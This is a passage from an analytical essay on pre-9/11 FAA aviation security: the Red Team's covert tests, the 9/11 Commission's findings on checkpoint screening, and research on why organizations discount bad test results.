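Dzakovic filed a separate reprisal complaint with the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates such cases itself. Kaplan promised in March 2003 to pursue it vigorously. No published record shows how it ended. In 2006 Dzakovic still described himself as sidelined, which suggests that the complaint had not returned him to work he considered meaningful.

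### The report of a gun

Dzakovic also made an accusation, separate from the Red Team's findings, about the FAA's statements on whether the hijackers had used guns. On the afternoon of September 11, he was collecting information in an FAA operations center when it received a report that someone had used a firearm on one of the hijacked aircraft. Staff included the report in an executive summary for the Administrator that evening, but days later she announced that the hijackers had used no guns. Dzakovic said that when journalists raised the matter months afterward, the FAA first denied that the summary existed, then admitted that it did but called it inaccurate. He asked the 9/11 Commission to find out whether the agency had deceived the public.

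Summaries written on the day of a disaster often contain mistakes, so the correction is not suspicious in itself, but denying that the document existed would be. The commission's final report describes hijackers who used knives, an irritant spray and bomb threats, and it does not support the story of a gun. One passenger's call from United Airlines Flight 93 had raised the possibility of a gun, but the commission found no evidence of one at the crash site or on the cockpit voice recorder.

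## The 9/11 Commission's diagnosis

The Inspector General's investigators had asked whether FAA managers hid the Red Team's results. The 9/11 Commission asked why the government as a whole had failed to stop the attacks. Its main answer is in *Foresight-and Hindsight*, the eleventh chapter of its July 2004 final report, which sorts the government's failures into four kinds: imagination, policy, capabilities and management.

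### Four kinds of failure

The commissioners used "failure of imagination" to mean that officials knew al Qaeda was dangerous but did not grasp how many people it might kill, or how soon. The group and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans before September 11. The last national intelligence estimate on terrorism before the attacks, a 1997 update, mentioned bin Laden in three sentences and did not mention al Qaeda. Even Richard Clarke, the White House's senior counterterrorism official, wrote of hundreds of American deaths rather than thousands when he asked the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, a week before the attacks to picture the day after a strike.

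The policy failure was that neither President Clinton nor President Bush confronted al Qaeda's sanctuary in Afghanistan with anything stronger than diplomacy, covert action and the missile strikes of August 1998. Capabilities fell short because agencies kept using Cold War tools. For example, the military command defending North American airspace sometimes planned for hijacked aircraft, but only those coming from overseas. Management failed because agencies did not share what they knew or put anyone in charge of combining it. The commission compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests for a patient, with no attending physician to make sure they work as a team.

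Most of this concerns the CIA, the FBI and the military. The commissioners did write that the FAA's capacity for "aggressive, anticipatory security measures" was especially weak. They thought that a serious study of how a suicide hijacking would fare against each layer of security could have led to several changes:

- longer no-fly lists
- searches of the passengers CAPPS selected
- air marshals on domestic flights
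- stronger cockpit doors
- warnings to crews about a new kind of hijacking
- different training for air traffic controllers and their managers

The commission also observed that agencies sometimes make a mission fit their abilities "by defining away the hardest part of their job." Officials come to accept that fixing a known weakness would be too costly or disruptive. The FAA's decision to treat tests with realistic mock bombs as training fits this description.

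### Making imagination routine

The commission thought the government did have imaginative people. Clarke had worried about aircraft as weapons since at least the 1996 Atlanta Olympics, and he credited the idea more to Tom Clancy's novels than to intelligence warnings. In 1998 he ran a paper exercise in which terrorists seized a Learjet in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it toward Washington. Pentagon officials said they could scramble fighters but would have to ask the President for rules of engagement, and they had no mechanism for doing so. The exercise ended without a clear solution.

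The commissioners concluded that one official with the right idea changes little, and that the government needed a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination." They believed it already had one. In the decades after Pearl Harbor, intelligence agencies had developed methods for avoiding surprise attack, mostly with the Soviet Union in mind. Nearly all of these methods had four steps:

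1. Think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack.
2. Identify telltale signs of the most dangerous possibilities.
3. Collect intelligence on those signs where feasible.
4. Adopt defenses against the most dangerous possibilities, or at least arrange for earlier warning.

The commission reasoned that if the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had studied from al Qaeda's side how to use an airliner as a weapon, it could soon have seen that the hard part was finding someone willing to die who could also fly a large jet. Terrorists had never had such a pilot before. Suspected extremists in flight training would then have been a telltale sign, and the agencies that collect intelligence would have been told to report any they found. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote a memo about possible terrorists at flight schools. The next month immigration officers arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, whose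 behavior at a Minnesota flight school had aroused suspicion. CIA leaders received a briefing about him headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly," but nobody had asked for this kind of information, and it had no effect on warnings.

On the fourth step, neither the intelligence agencies nor aviation security experts analyzed how well an aircraft's defenses would work against hijackers, suicidal or not. The commission concluded that the methods "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried."

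This is the most useful part of the diagnosis, because it replaces a vague complaint with tasks that an agency can assign. But the commissioners knew which scenario had come true, while an analyst in 1999 would have had to consider bombs in baggage, shoulder-fired missiles, chemical weapons and many other possibilities, each with its own signs to watch for. The second step is to concentrate on the most dangerous ones, which requires ranking them, and the FAA's analysts had ranked suicide hijacking low.

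### The Red Team in the commission's account

The commission did not mention the FAA's Red Team when discussing imagination or capabilities. The chapter does use the term "red team" in its argument about imagination, but to mean analysis from the enemy's perspective, which the commission faulted the Counterterrorist Center for not doing. An endnote to the final report's first chapter mentions the FAA team's work, but only to explain that the team had not tested Logan's checkpoints in the two years before the attacks.

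The commission's staff covered aviation security at greater length in a monograph on the four hijacked flights, *Staff Report* (2004). According to the National Archives' *Staff Monographs*, the government released it in January 2005 and replaced it that September with a less redacted version.

The monograph's section on checkpoints has one paragraph about the Red Team's results. The staff called the team "elite" and wrote that it had concentrated on explosives in 2000 and 2001. They gave detection rates from its 1997 and 1998 tests and listed significant screening problems. Government reviewers blacked out both rates and every problem except a lack of supervision at checkpoints. The rates date from the years of the national checkpoint series, so they would be a good check on Dzakovic's claim that screeners caught about 10 percent of test objects.

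According to the monograph's notes, the team had not tested checkpoints at Newark or Dulles in the previous two years either. It had tested Dulles's explosives detection system for checked bags, which passed an undisclosed number of tests. The Red Team therefore had no recent findings about any of the three checkpoint operations that mattered most on September 11, so nobody at those airports could have ignored one.

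The staff had a sound reason to say so little. They started with what al Qaeda had to do to carry out its plan, and set aside the layers of security that the hijackers did not need to defeat. This works well for explaining a single attack but is less suited to judging a testing program that covered many kinds of attack. The paragraph on the Red Team does not discuss what the FAA did with the results, although the commissioners had questioned Garvey, Mead and Dzakovic about that in May 2003.

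### What the FAA's analysts had imagined

The 9/11 Commission's staff found that the FAA had officially considered the possibility of suicide hijackings by at least March 1998. In reports from 1998 and 1999, the agency's intelligence unit mentioned the possibility that al Qaeda would hijack an airliner and crash it into an American landmark.

An August 1999 paper summarized what the unit knew about bin Laden and hijacking and set out a few scenarios. The analysts judged a suicide hijacking "an option of last resort." They believed the main goal of a hijacking would be to free Omar Abdel Rahman, the "Blind Sheikh," and other extremists from American prisons. A suicide attack would leave the hijackers with no live hostages to exchange and no one to negotiate with.

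This reasoning holds only if the hijackers wanted prisoners released. Al Qaeda had sent suicide bombers against two US embassies in Africa the year before, and had not offered to bargain. The commission remarked that intelligence analysts could have clarified what kind of dialogue al Qaeda wanted, but the CIA wrote no assessment of possible hijackings. FAA and airline officials also told the staff that a leading expert on suicide terrorism who spoke at an aviation security conference in 1997 did not believe terrorists would use such tactics in aviation.

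In 2000 and early 2001 the FAA gave airlines and airports a presentation that raised the possibility of a suicide hijacking and then discounted it. "Fortunately," it read, "we have no indication that any group is currently thinking in that direction." This accurately described the evidence, since the Commission's staff found no sign that anyone at the FAA had specific intelligence of a plot to hijack aircraft in the United States and use them as weapons.

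The FAA's analysts came closer to anticipating the attacks in the spring of 2001, when the agency briefed security officials at 19 of the largest airports, including Logan, Newark and Dulles. The briefings repeated that a hijacking was more likely abroad, where hijackers could find a safe haven. But they made an exception for hijackers who wanted to die "in a spectacular explosion" rather than trade hostages, for whom a domestic hijacking "would probably be preferable."

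The FAA's intelligence unit also sent the agency's leaders a daily summary, and the number of these that named bin Laden or al Qaeda is easy to misread as a count of warnings. The staff reviewed the 105 summaries issued between April 1 and September 10, 2001:

| Content of the summary | Number |
|---|---|
| All summaries in the period | 105 |
| Named bin Laden, al Qaeda or both | 52 |
| Of those 52, mentioned hijacking as something al Qaeda could do or was training for | 5 |
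| Of those 52, mentioned suicide operations, but not against aviation | 2 |
| Of those 52, mentioned defenses against an air attack on the G-8 summit in Genoa | 1 |

Most of the 52 summaries concerned threats overseas. Fewer than one in ten mentioned that al Qaeda could hijack an aircraft, and none described the plot. Still, the mentions were frequent enough that anyone who read the summaries would have known about bin Laden. Yet Monte Belger, the FAA's deputy administrator, and his assistant told the commission that they had been basically unaware of the threat from him and al Qaeda. The senior operations executives of American and United did not know that the threat had risen that summer.

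In early July 2001, General Michael Canavan, the head of Civil Aviation Security, attended a White House meeting about the rising threat. He recalled hearing that an attack would probably come overseas. The FAA's next security directives, on July 27, dealt with charter flights to Cuba, identifying armed police officers, and an Egyptian man who officials thought was insane. Later directives added a few names to the no-fly list and increased security for flights carrying the author Salman Rushdie. None of these directives changed what screeners did at domestic checkpoints.

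### Failure to imagine or failure to act

The Congressional Research Service's *Aviation Security-Related Findings and Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission* (2005), a summary for legislators, lists five weaknesses that the hijackers exploited. It reports the commission's view that a failure of imagination was behind all of them. This is convincing for some of the five, where the FAA had a mistaken picture of the enemy. The agency designed prescreening to catch bombers who did not want to die, and it trained crews to cooperate with hijackers who wanted to land.

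The list also includes lax checkpoint screening, which a failure of imagination does not explain, because the FAA had been measuring how often screeners missed weapons for more than 20 years. The commission's own evidence points instead to failures of capability and management. The FAA could not get its rule on screening companies through the government's reviews, and the staff found that its intelligence unit was "not well connected" to the agency's policymakers.

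After the attacks, FAA leaders told Congress that they had never conceived of aircraft as weapons. This surprised several people the commission's staff interviewed, because the agency had considered that possibility. One FAA security official said that someone was bound to crash an aircraft into a building sooner or later. The intelligence unit wrote to a congressional inquiry to correct the public record, and the commission's staff credited it for doing so.

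The *Staff Report* quotes testimony in which Dzakovic argued that security staff do not need to know whether a hijacker plans a suicide attack or wants to go to Miami, because they have to stop the hijacking first and can worry about the motive later. On this view, the FAA had enough reason to act even without foreseeing a suicide attack, but it failed to do so despite its legal duty to protect passengers from hijackers and its evidence that checkpoints were weak.

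He was right that finding a gun at a checkpoint stops a hijacker whatever the motive, but motive affects how much risk a regulator will accept. The FAA expected hijackers to negotiate and crews to land the aircraft safely. Under that assumption, a man with a pocketknife was a limited danger. If hijackers intended to fly the aircraft into a building, the same pocketknife could contribute to thousands of deaths. The agency could see without any imagination that screeners were breaking its rules, but it needed some to recognize that the rules themselves were too permissive.

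Defenders of the officials usually argue that hindsight makes the true warning stand out. The commission quoted Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of Pearl Harbor, who wrote that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event but full of conflicting meanings before it. Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijacking would have been one speculative theory among tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, of terrorist threats. The FAA's intelligence unit alone received nearly 200 items a day, or about 70,000 a year.

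That is a good answer to anyone who thinks officials should have recognized the plot from the reports that reached the FAA, but a much weaker answer to complaints that the agency ignored the Red Team's warnings. A report that someone may be planning a hijacking is ambiguous, and its author may have invented it. When agents carry a mock bomb through a checkpoint, they directly observe how the checkpoint performs that day. Officials did not need to pick the right terrorist threat out of 70,000 items to know that such a result called for a response.

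Hindsight affects which test results seem important. The Red Team and the auditors had found serious weaknesses in baggage screening, access doors and checkpoints. If terrorists had instead used an unguarded door to get a bomb onto an aircraft, investigators would have asked why the FAA neglected access control. An official with a limited budget could not have known in 1999 which of these weaknesses an enemy would use first.

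FAA policymakers wanted either a security incident or "specific and credible" evidence of a threat before taking urgent action, although officials acknowledged that such evidence was rare. Without either, fixing a known weakness usually had to wait for rulemaking.

### How the hijackers got through

Ten of the 19 hijackers were selectees, marked for extra security. *The Four Flights*, an earlier 9/11 Commission staff statement, put the number at nine. The later total of ten includes Mohamed Atta, whom CAPPS apparently picked at random when he began his journey in Portland, Maine.

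| Flight | Airport | Hijackers | Selectees | Effect of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | Logan | 5 | 4 | Two men's bags scanned for explosives; Atta's held in Portland until he boarded; no effect on the fourth man |
| United 175 | Logan | 5 | 0 | None |
| American 77 | Dulles | 5 | 5 | Two men's bags held until they boarded; no effect on the other three |
| United 93 | Newark | 4 | 1 | One bag scanned for explosives |

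The system therefore singled out more than half of the hijackers but hindered none of them. Under the manual program that airlines used from 1996, selectees' carry-on items were also searched. The FAA dropped this requirement when it ordered airlines to switch to CAPPS in October 1997. In another document, which set out measures for the alert level in force on September 11, the FAA still told screeners to check selectees' carry-on bags and to pat the passengers down or scan them with a hand wand. Video from Portland and Dulles shows no sign that screeners did so.

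Dulles was the only airport where cameras recorded any of the main checkpoints. Three of the five hijackers of Flight 77 set off a metal detector there. Khalid al Mihdhar then went through a second detector without setting it off. Majed Moqed and Nawaf al Hazmi set off the second one too, so screeners checked them with a hand wand and let them through. They also swiped al Hazmi's shoulder bag for traces of explosives.

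At the staff's request, an expert in checkpoint enforcement watched the recording and judged the screening "marginal at best." The screeners had used the wand sloppily and had not found out what set off the alarms for two of the men. They had also neglected the required random hand searches of carry-on bags, but by the late 1990s screeners could largely satisfy that requirement by swiping a bag for explosives, which would not have revealed a knife.

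The hijackers probably carried knives that the rules allowed. The FAA barred blades of four inches or more. For shorter blades, airlines followed the Checkpoint Operations Guide, which their trade associations had written with the FAA's cooperation. The guide allowed pocketknives unless a reasonable person would find them "menacing" or local law prohibited them. Records show that the hijackers bought at least seven knives, and investigators found 14 knives or parts of knives where Flight 93 crashed. None of the blades appeared to be four inches long.

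The guide restricted box cutters but did not explain how to tell one from a permitted "pocket utility knife." The 9/11 Commission's staff thought this arrangement let everyone avoid responsibility. The FAA told airlines to use common sense, then approved the industry's own definition of it, so neither the FAA nor the industry had to make an unpopular decision.

The FAA knew that small knives were a weakness. In 1993 it considered banning all knives but rejected the idea, because screeners would have struggled to find small blades and more sensitive detectors would have set off many false alarms. The next year its threat assessment warned that hijackers could threaten crews and passengers with the short-bladed knives allowed on board. A 1984 training video for United's crews showed actors holding a short knife to a crew member's throat. Yet inspectors never tested whether checkpoints could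 detect such knives, because the knives were not on the list of approved test objects.

### Would better screening have stopped them?

The 9/11 Commission's staff believed that the hijackers "did not count on a sloppy screener." The hijackers had taken test flights and wanted a method that would work at any airport, whoever was on duty. Metal detectors were set to find objects with at least as much metal as a small handgun, so a short knife might not trigger an alarm. If it did, a screener who followed the screening guide would normally hand the knife back.

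The hijackers' choice of airports supports this view. In the FAA's routine tests over the previous two years, screeners at Newark matched or beat the national average in all three categories, while those at Dulles fell below it for metal detectors and X-rays. The 9/11 Commission compared the checkpoints at all three airports and found that "nothing stands out." It concluded that the hijackers had simply booked large, heavily fueled aircraft that left at about the same time.

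Much of the Red Team's work was also irrelevant to the plot. Better CTX operators could not have stopped the hijackers, because there were no bombs in their checked bags. The hijackers also did not need an unguarded door to the ramp. There were no air marshals on board, since the FAA had only 33 and assigned them to international flights. Crews had orders to cooperate with hijackers under the Common Strategy, the standard procedure for a hijacking.

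There is some evidence, however, that the hijackers also brought items the rules did not allow. People on at least two flights reported Mace, pepper spray or something similar, which passengers could not carry without the airline's express permission. A passenger on Flight 77 reported box cutters. On three flights the hijackers claimed to have a bomb, and if they had built convincing fakes, screeners had a chance to notice the parts on an X-ray. The Red Team had tested that skill most often and found screeners poor at it.

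Screeners also sometimes went beyond the letter of the rules. In January 2001 screeners at Logan found a box cutter in a passenger's jacket and kept it. In March a passenger at the Kansas City airport surrendered a knife with a three-and-a-half-inch blade, about the size of some that the hijackers bought. A careful screener could therefore take away such weapons, but these cases don't show how often that happened. One airline manager who oversaw screening told the Commission's staff that, in practice, screeners did not use that kind of discretion.

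The Red Team's findings could most plausibly have made a difference to the decision not to search selectees at the checkpoint. Officials said they made that decision partly because they thought checkpoints were working. The team's national checkpoint series, in 1997 and 1998, contradicted that belief at about the time airlines were switching to CAPPS. If FAA leaders had accepted the results, they could have restored the searches with a security directive instead of waiting years for a new rule.

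They would still have faced other objections. A designer of CAPPS said policymakers feared that screeners would concentrate on selectees and neglect everyone else. Airlines worried about delays. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Justice Department had opposed emptying selectees' bags at the gate, and discrimination was a serious concern throughout the debate over profiling.

These searches would have required all five hijackers on Flight 77 to open their bags, but only one of the four on Flight 93 and none on Flight 175. A careful search could have found spray or a box cutter, or revealed that a hijacker was nervous. The staff thought it would have given the security system a better chance of depriving the men of an important weapon, but it would probably not have deprived them of their knives.

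Screeners had many opportunities to stop a hijacker because there were 19 of them. If each man had an independent 10 percent chance of being stopped, the probability that all of them would get through is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14 percent. With a 20 percent chance, it falls to about 1 percent. A modest improvement in screening might therefore have stopped at least one of them, as long as the men were carrying something that screeners would act on.

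But stopping one hijacker would not necessarily have saved an aircraft, since four were enough to take over Flight 93. An arrest might have helped stop the others if police had quickly realized what the man was planning. However, the first hijackers passed through security only about two and a half hours before the first takeover, and a passenger with a can of pepper spray would not have looked like part of a large conspiracy.

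Visibly stricter screening might have worked earlier, while al Qaeda was still planning. Its operatives studied American airports in person, so they would have noticed if screeners had started opening bags and questioning passengers about small blades. The regulations required airlines to "prevent or deter" the carrying of weapons, and the industry had blocked an FAA attempt to replace "deter" with "detect." Admiral Flynn told the staff that screening only for deterrence was unlikely to deter anyone in the long run. He had a point, because operatives who make repeated trips will learn whether screeners find weapons.

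It is impossible to know whether deterrence would have ended the plot or only changed it. Al Qaeda found other operatives when some could not enter the United States. It might have responded to stricter checkpoints by choosing weapons that were harder to find, or flights from another country. Similarly, the 9/11 Commission thought that one of the best-known missed opportunities, putting two of the hijackers on a watchlist when they first arrived in January 2000, would probably not have prevented the attacks on its own.

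Acting on the Red Team's findings would have given screeners a better chance of finding some of what the hijackers carried, and perhaps of disrupting one or two of the four hijacking teams. The case that it would have stopped all four is much weaker. Stopping them all would probably have required the FAA to change the rules on knives, the instructions to crews or the design of cockpit doors, and the Red Team's published findings did not call for any of these changes.

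### What the civil suits decided

The courts came close to ruling on some of these questions. Most of the victims' families accepted money from a federal compensation fund and gave up the right to sue the airlines. Others sued the airlines, the screening companies and additional defendants for negligence. In September 2003 Judge Alvin Hellerstein of the federal court in Manhattan allowed the main claims to proceed in *In re September 11 Litigation*. He held that the airlines and screening companies owed a duty of care to people on the ground as well as to passengers. He also held that they could have foreseen a deadly crash if hijackers took control of an aircraft, even though no one had used an airliner in this way before.

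This resembles Dzakovic's argument that security staff had to stop hijackers whatever their motive. But the judge was deciding only whether the cases could go forward, and at that stage a court assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true. He did not find that any screener had been careless or that better screening would have prevented the attacks.

No jury considered those questions. The last wrongful-death case, over the death of Mark Bavis on Flight 175, settled in September 2011, shortly before trial. Defendants settle for many reasons, including the cost and publicity of a trial, so the payments are not evidence of fault. The suits also did not decide whether FAA managers had suppressed the Red Team's results.

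### Bad enforcement and bad rules

The *Staff Report* says that layers of security must "guard against the right problems." A checkpoint and a crew are two layers, but they will not stop a suicidal hijacker with a knife if the checkpoint is not meant to stop knives and the crew is not prepared for a suicide hijacking.

A test can show that staff are applying a rule badly without showing that the rule addresses the wrong attack. Soon after the hijackings, FAA inspectors tested the walk-through metal detectors at the two Logan checkpoints that served Flight 11, and both failed to detect a small-caliber gun. A covert test could have revealed this serious fault earlier, but even perfectly adjusted machines would still have been designed to detect handguns.

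A badly enforced ban on knives could keep more of them off aircraft than perfect enforcement of the four-inch rule. After September 11, the FAA banned knives, but the Inspector General's testers reportedly still got them past screeners 70 percent of the time. At that rate, screeners would have caught about 30 of 100 hidden short knives. Under the old rules, screeners who found all 100 would have returned nearly all of them to their owners.

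The FAA's field offices could not have discovered this problem with their standard tests, in which a screener failed by missing a prohibited object. The Red Team had more freedom, and its agents could have acted out the hijacking that the intelligence unit had described by boarding with legal knives and asking flight crews how they would respond. The analysts and the Red Team belonged to the same division, but no published record shows that anyone asked the team to do so.

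Such a test might not have changed the rule. FAA officials had known since at least 1994 that a hijacker could use a short knife, and they had decided that a ban would be too hard to enforce. To persuade them, the testers would have had to show what a hijacker could do once he had the knife on board, including if he did not want to land.

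## Why organizations discount bad test results

FAA headquarters received evidence for years that airport screening was weak, but screeners' ability to find weapons never improved for long. Researchers have seen similar behavior at NASA, in hospitals and in large companies, and have offered several explanations. These explanations are compatible, but some fit the FAA much better than others.

### Quiet years as proof of safety

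The 9/11 Commission's staff reported that many people in the aviation system took a decade without a domestic hijacking or bombing as confirmation that screening worked. The strength of that evidence depends on how often people attempted attacks.

If terrorists attempt attacks at random, an average of *L* times per decade, and screeners catch a share *d* of the attempts, the chance of a decade without a successful attack is *e*^(−*L*(1 − *d*)). The table compares good screeners, who catch 90 percent of attempts, with bad ones, who catch 10 percent.

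| Attempts per decade (*L*) | Chance of a quiet decade, good screeners | Chance of a quiet decade, bad screeners | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.0% | 91.4% | 1.08 to 1 |
| 1 | 90.5% | 40.7% | 2.2 to 1 |
| 5 | 60.7% | 1.1% | About 55 to 1 |

An official might start out thinking that good and bad screening are equally likely. A quiet decade should then raise the official's confidence in the screeners from 50 to 52 percent if terrorists try only once a century, or to 98 percent if they try five times a decade.

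Arrests would have helped officials tell these situations apart. With five attempts a decade and good screeners, checkpoints would catch four or five attackers on average. If nobody gets through and nobody is caught, then nobody tried. In this model the chance of that is exp(−*L*) whatever the detection rate, so such a decade is no evidence of how good the screening is. James May of the Air Transport Association defended the airlines' record by citing the billions of passengers carried safely rather than the number of terrorists caught.

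Test results are much more informative. If good screeners miss a bomb 10 percent of the time and bad ones miss it 90 percent of the time, a single missed mock bomb favors bad screening by 9 to 1. Two independent misses favor it by 81 to 1, which outweighs a quiet decade even if terrorists tried five times. The Red Team recorded 31 misses in a row at Frankfurt. The comparison assumes that good screeners would have caught 90 percent of the team's mock bombs, which a manager could reasonably have disputed.

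Security can also deter attackers, so screening may partly explain a low *L*. But it deters terrorists only while they believe it is good, and the covert tests gave officials reason to doubt that terrorists would still believe this if they looked more closely.

Experiments suggest that people draw too much comfort from lucky escapes. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) examined near misses, events in which chance helped to avert a failure. In the first experiment, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager with the near miss about as well as the one who succeeded, but rated the one who failed significantly differently.

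Later experiments tested what people do after a near miss. In one, both groups saw the same failure data, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group tended to choose the riskier option. In a computer task shown in Dillon and Tinsley's published materials, students directed a vehicle's daily operations, could look up estimates of wheel damage, and had payoffs at stake. The researchers considered whether participants were sensibly revising the odds, as in the calculation above, but concluded that near misses made people feel safer without reducing the statistical risk.

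How people respond to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios that included a hurricane and an oil rig in a storm's path. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur became more willing to take risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened became more careful.

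When covert testers get past security, the result resembles a near miss, because a real attacker could have caused a disaster. Officials could have seen the 31 suitcases in the Frankfurt results as harmless or as bombs loaded onto airliners. Dzakovic preferred the second view and described his team's work as "mock destroying aircraft."

Professional knowledge does not seem to remove the effect. Newswise reported on studies of flood and hurricane risk in which both risk experts and the public took fewer precautions after a near miss. Any alarm that a near miss does cause also fades. *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events* combined a field study with two laboratory experiments and found that, as time passed, people thought a failed terrorist attack had come less close to succeeding. By 2001, six years had passed since the plot to bomb airliners over the Pacific.

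Organizations may also discount tests because they do no harm. Keith, Horvath and Klamar (2020), in *The more severe the merrier*, gave written descriptions of mistakes to 216 people in a study about university life and 121 in a study about work. Participants learned more from mistakes with severe consequences. When a screener misses a mock bomb, the agent takes it back and the flight leaves on time. If the finding carries over to covert tests, organizations will learn less from them than from real attacks that reveal the same weakness.

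### When deviance becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. She called the process that led to the launch "the normalization of deviance." In the essay *Disaster Incubation*, ccrm90 summarizes the idea as groups gradually developing a work culture that accepts, ignores or overlooks certain risks.

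The risk on *Challenger* came from the rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets. Hot gas had damaged seals on earlier flights, although the design did not allow for such damage. Engineers examined the damage and judged it acceptable, and the shuttle came home safely. They could then compare new damage with damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design. Each decision looked reasonable, and nobody had to break a rule knowingly.

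NASA later lost *Columbia* in a similar way. Foam had struck the shuttle on at least seven earlier launches without destroying it, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*.

The FAA's standards shifted in much the same way. Although the tests had changed, screeners' results in 1987 and 1998 were worse than those that had alarmed the agency and the airlines in 1978. The FAA's response did not become more urgent.

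The alert level is another example. The 9/11 Commission's staff found that aviation security was at an intermediate alert level in the summer of 2001, as it had been "for quite some time." The FAA required this level when a terrorist group able to attack civil aviation was likely to strike US targets, or when civil disturbances threatened aviation. The staff likened it to "a permanent Code Yellow." Airport workers were unlikely to treat a warning as unusual when it had been in force for years.

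Vaughan's explanation only partly fits FAA headquarters. She described people who had come to regard a danger signal as acceptable. FAA officials seem to have grown used to failure, but they still called their detection rates unsatisfactory and spent years on a rule to improve them.

The explanation fits airport staff better. Banja (2010) argued in *The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery* that medical workers can violate important standards for years once the violations have become routine. The same may be true of the airport employees who let the Inspector General's testers follow them through secure doors. Holding a door for a stranger is polite and almost never leads to an attack, so workers had little experience to teach them to stop.

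The organizational researcher Scott Snook used the term "drift" for a related process in which groups repeat practices that save effort locally but conflict with the wider rules. Screeners did something similar when they swabbed bags for explosives to meet a requirement for random hand searches.

### Certain costs and uncertain benefits

Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins, two management scholars, focused on problems that people notice but leave alone, whereas normalization explains why people stop noticing a problem. *Predictable surprises* (Bazerman and Watkins, 2008) sorts the obstacles to prevention into psychological, organizational and political ones, and uses aviation security before September 11 as one of its main cases. According to MDWiki's *Predictable surprise*, prevention usually requires a large investment now, brings benefits only later, and often faces opposition from groups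 that do not benefit.

Opposition can defeat a security measure even when its benefits exceed its costs. Suppose a measure costs ten airlines $30 million a year each, or $300 million in total, and is worth $1 a year to each of 500 million passengers. Society gains a net $200 million a year. But an airline that stands to lose $30 million a year has far more reason to hire lobbyists than a passenger who stands to gain $1 has to write to Congress.

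Officials face a similar imbalance over time. Suppose screening is so weak that terrorists would destroy a US airliner once every 20 years on average. An FAA Administrator who serves five years, about as long as Garvey did, has a 22 percent chance of facing such an attack. A reform that halves the danger lowers that chance to 12 percent. To get the reform, the Administrator must quarrel with the airlines, but would probably have left office without an attack even if nothing had changed.

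There is some evidence of this pressure at the FAA. Salon quoted the 9/11 Commission's final report on "great pressures" to "control security costs." It also quoted Boyd, a critic who had worked for two airlines, as saying that the FAA and the carriers cared only about avoiding lines and delays. His claim is too strong, since the FAA was spending heavily on explosives detection equipment. But machines that the government paid for did not provoke the airlines the way a rule on screening companies did.

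A blog review by criticreview argued that the airlines were right to oppose expensive measures because nobody could have foreseen a death toll equal to 41 simultaneous crashes of aircraft carrying 78 people each. This is a fair point about the scale of September 11, but it does not apply to what the FAA regarded as the main danger, another bombing like that of Pan Am 103. The FAA also had a legal duty to protect passengers whatever the industry's costs, so a position that was reasonable for an airline was not necessarily reasonable for the FAA.

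The reviewer's other, stronger objection is that Bazerman and Watkins based a general theory of preventable disasters largely on just two cases, aviation security and auditor independence.

This explanation accounts well for the years of delay to the screening rule and the airlines' resistance to matching bags with passengers, but it is a poor explanation for the FAA's failure to track whether airlines had kept their promises. Tracking would have required a database and a few staff, and airlines had little reason to lobby against letting a field office see a letter.

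### Bad news on its way up

Research on organizational silence looks at what employees keep from their superiors. Micah Zenko, who studied red teams at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, said at the launch of his 2015 book that some people in hierarchies stay quiet because they fear retaliation, but that most do so because they think speaking up is pointless (*Red Team*, the council's transcript of the event).

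A damaging finding can get lost on its way up a chain of managers even if each one usually passes it on. Suppose each manager has an 80 percent chance of passing it on intact. The chance that it stays intact is 64 percent after two managers and only 41 percent after four. A manager can weaken a finding without lying, by shortening the report or choosing a milder word.

General Motors is a well-documented example. In 2014 the company hired a law firm to investigate a faulty ignition switch that had killed drivers and passengers. Zenko told students on a conference call (transcript published by the Council on Foreign Relations) that managers had told engineers to describe defects in language that played down the risk. The company also set up committees and subcommittees that studied problems without fixing them. He blamed a board that had made quarterly profits its clear priority.

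Leaders can also encourage reporting. BYU News reported that Peter Madsen found NASA staff were better at recording near misses when leaders acted on what they said about safety and stressed a project's importance. *Columbia* launched during a period when few people were reporting near misses. A Council on Foreign Relations teaching guide to Zenko's book recommends a study by James Detert and Linda Treviño of how supervisors and "skip-level" leaders, those above an employee's own boss, influence whether people speak up.

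Silence among staff is one of the weaker explanations for the FAA's behavior. Few levels separated the Red Team from the Administrator, and its written reports did reach headquarters. Dzakovic said in 2002 that the FAA's top officials were fully aware of the results. A year later he told the 9/11 Commission that managers had ordered agents "in some cases" not to write up their findings. Even if they did, by his account the agency's leaders already knew how often the team succeeded.

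Dzakovic wrote to the Administrator and took his case to outside agencies, although he and his colleagues believed that managers were doing nothing. His actions don't fit the explanation that most employees stay quiet because nobody listens, since the agents should then have reported less as the years passed. But he was unusual. One witness withdrew from the Inspector General's inquiry, and others may have kept quiet.

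The FAA's combined detection rate for easy and hard tests is a better example of softened bad news, because people who relied on it felt reassured even though no inspector had meant to reassure them.

### Testers without authority

Zenko interviewed more than 200 people for his book and included the FAA among its seventeen case studies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Think Like the Enemy, Urges Zenko in New Book on Red Teams* (2015). His explanation is that red teams can find problems but must rely on someone else to fix them. He therefore considered support from the boss the most important condition for success. A review by King, in *Red Team*, lists his other five:

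- keeping the team independent but well informed about the organization
- choosing skeptics who are also tactful
- varying the methods
- being willing to hear bad news and act on it
- using red teams only as much as necessary

A red team can be too distant from the people it tests or too close to them. A Marine Corps red teamer told Zenko that his group had felt like children at a separate table, where nobody listened to them. But a team that works too closely with the people it tests soon starts to share their assumptions.

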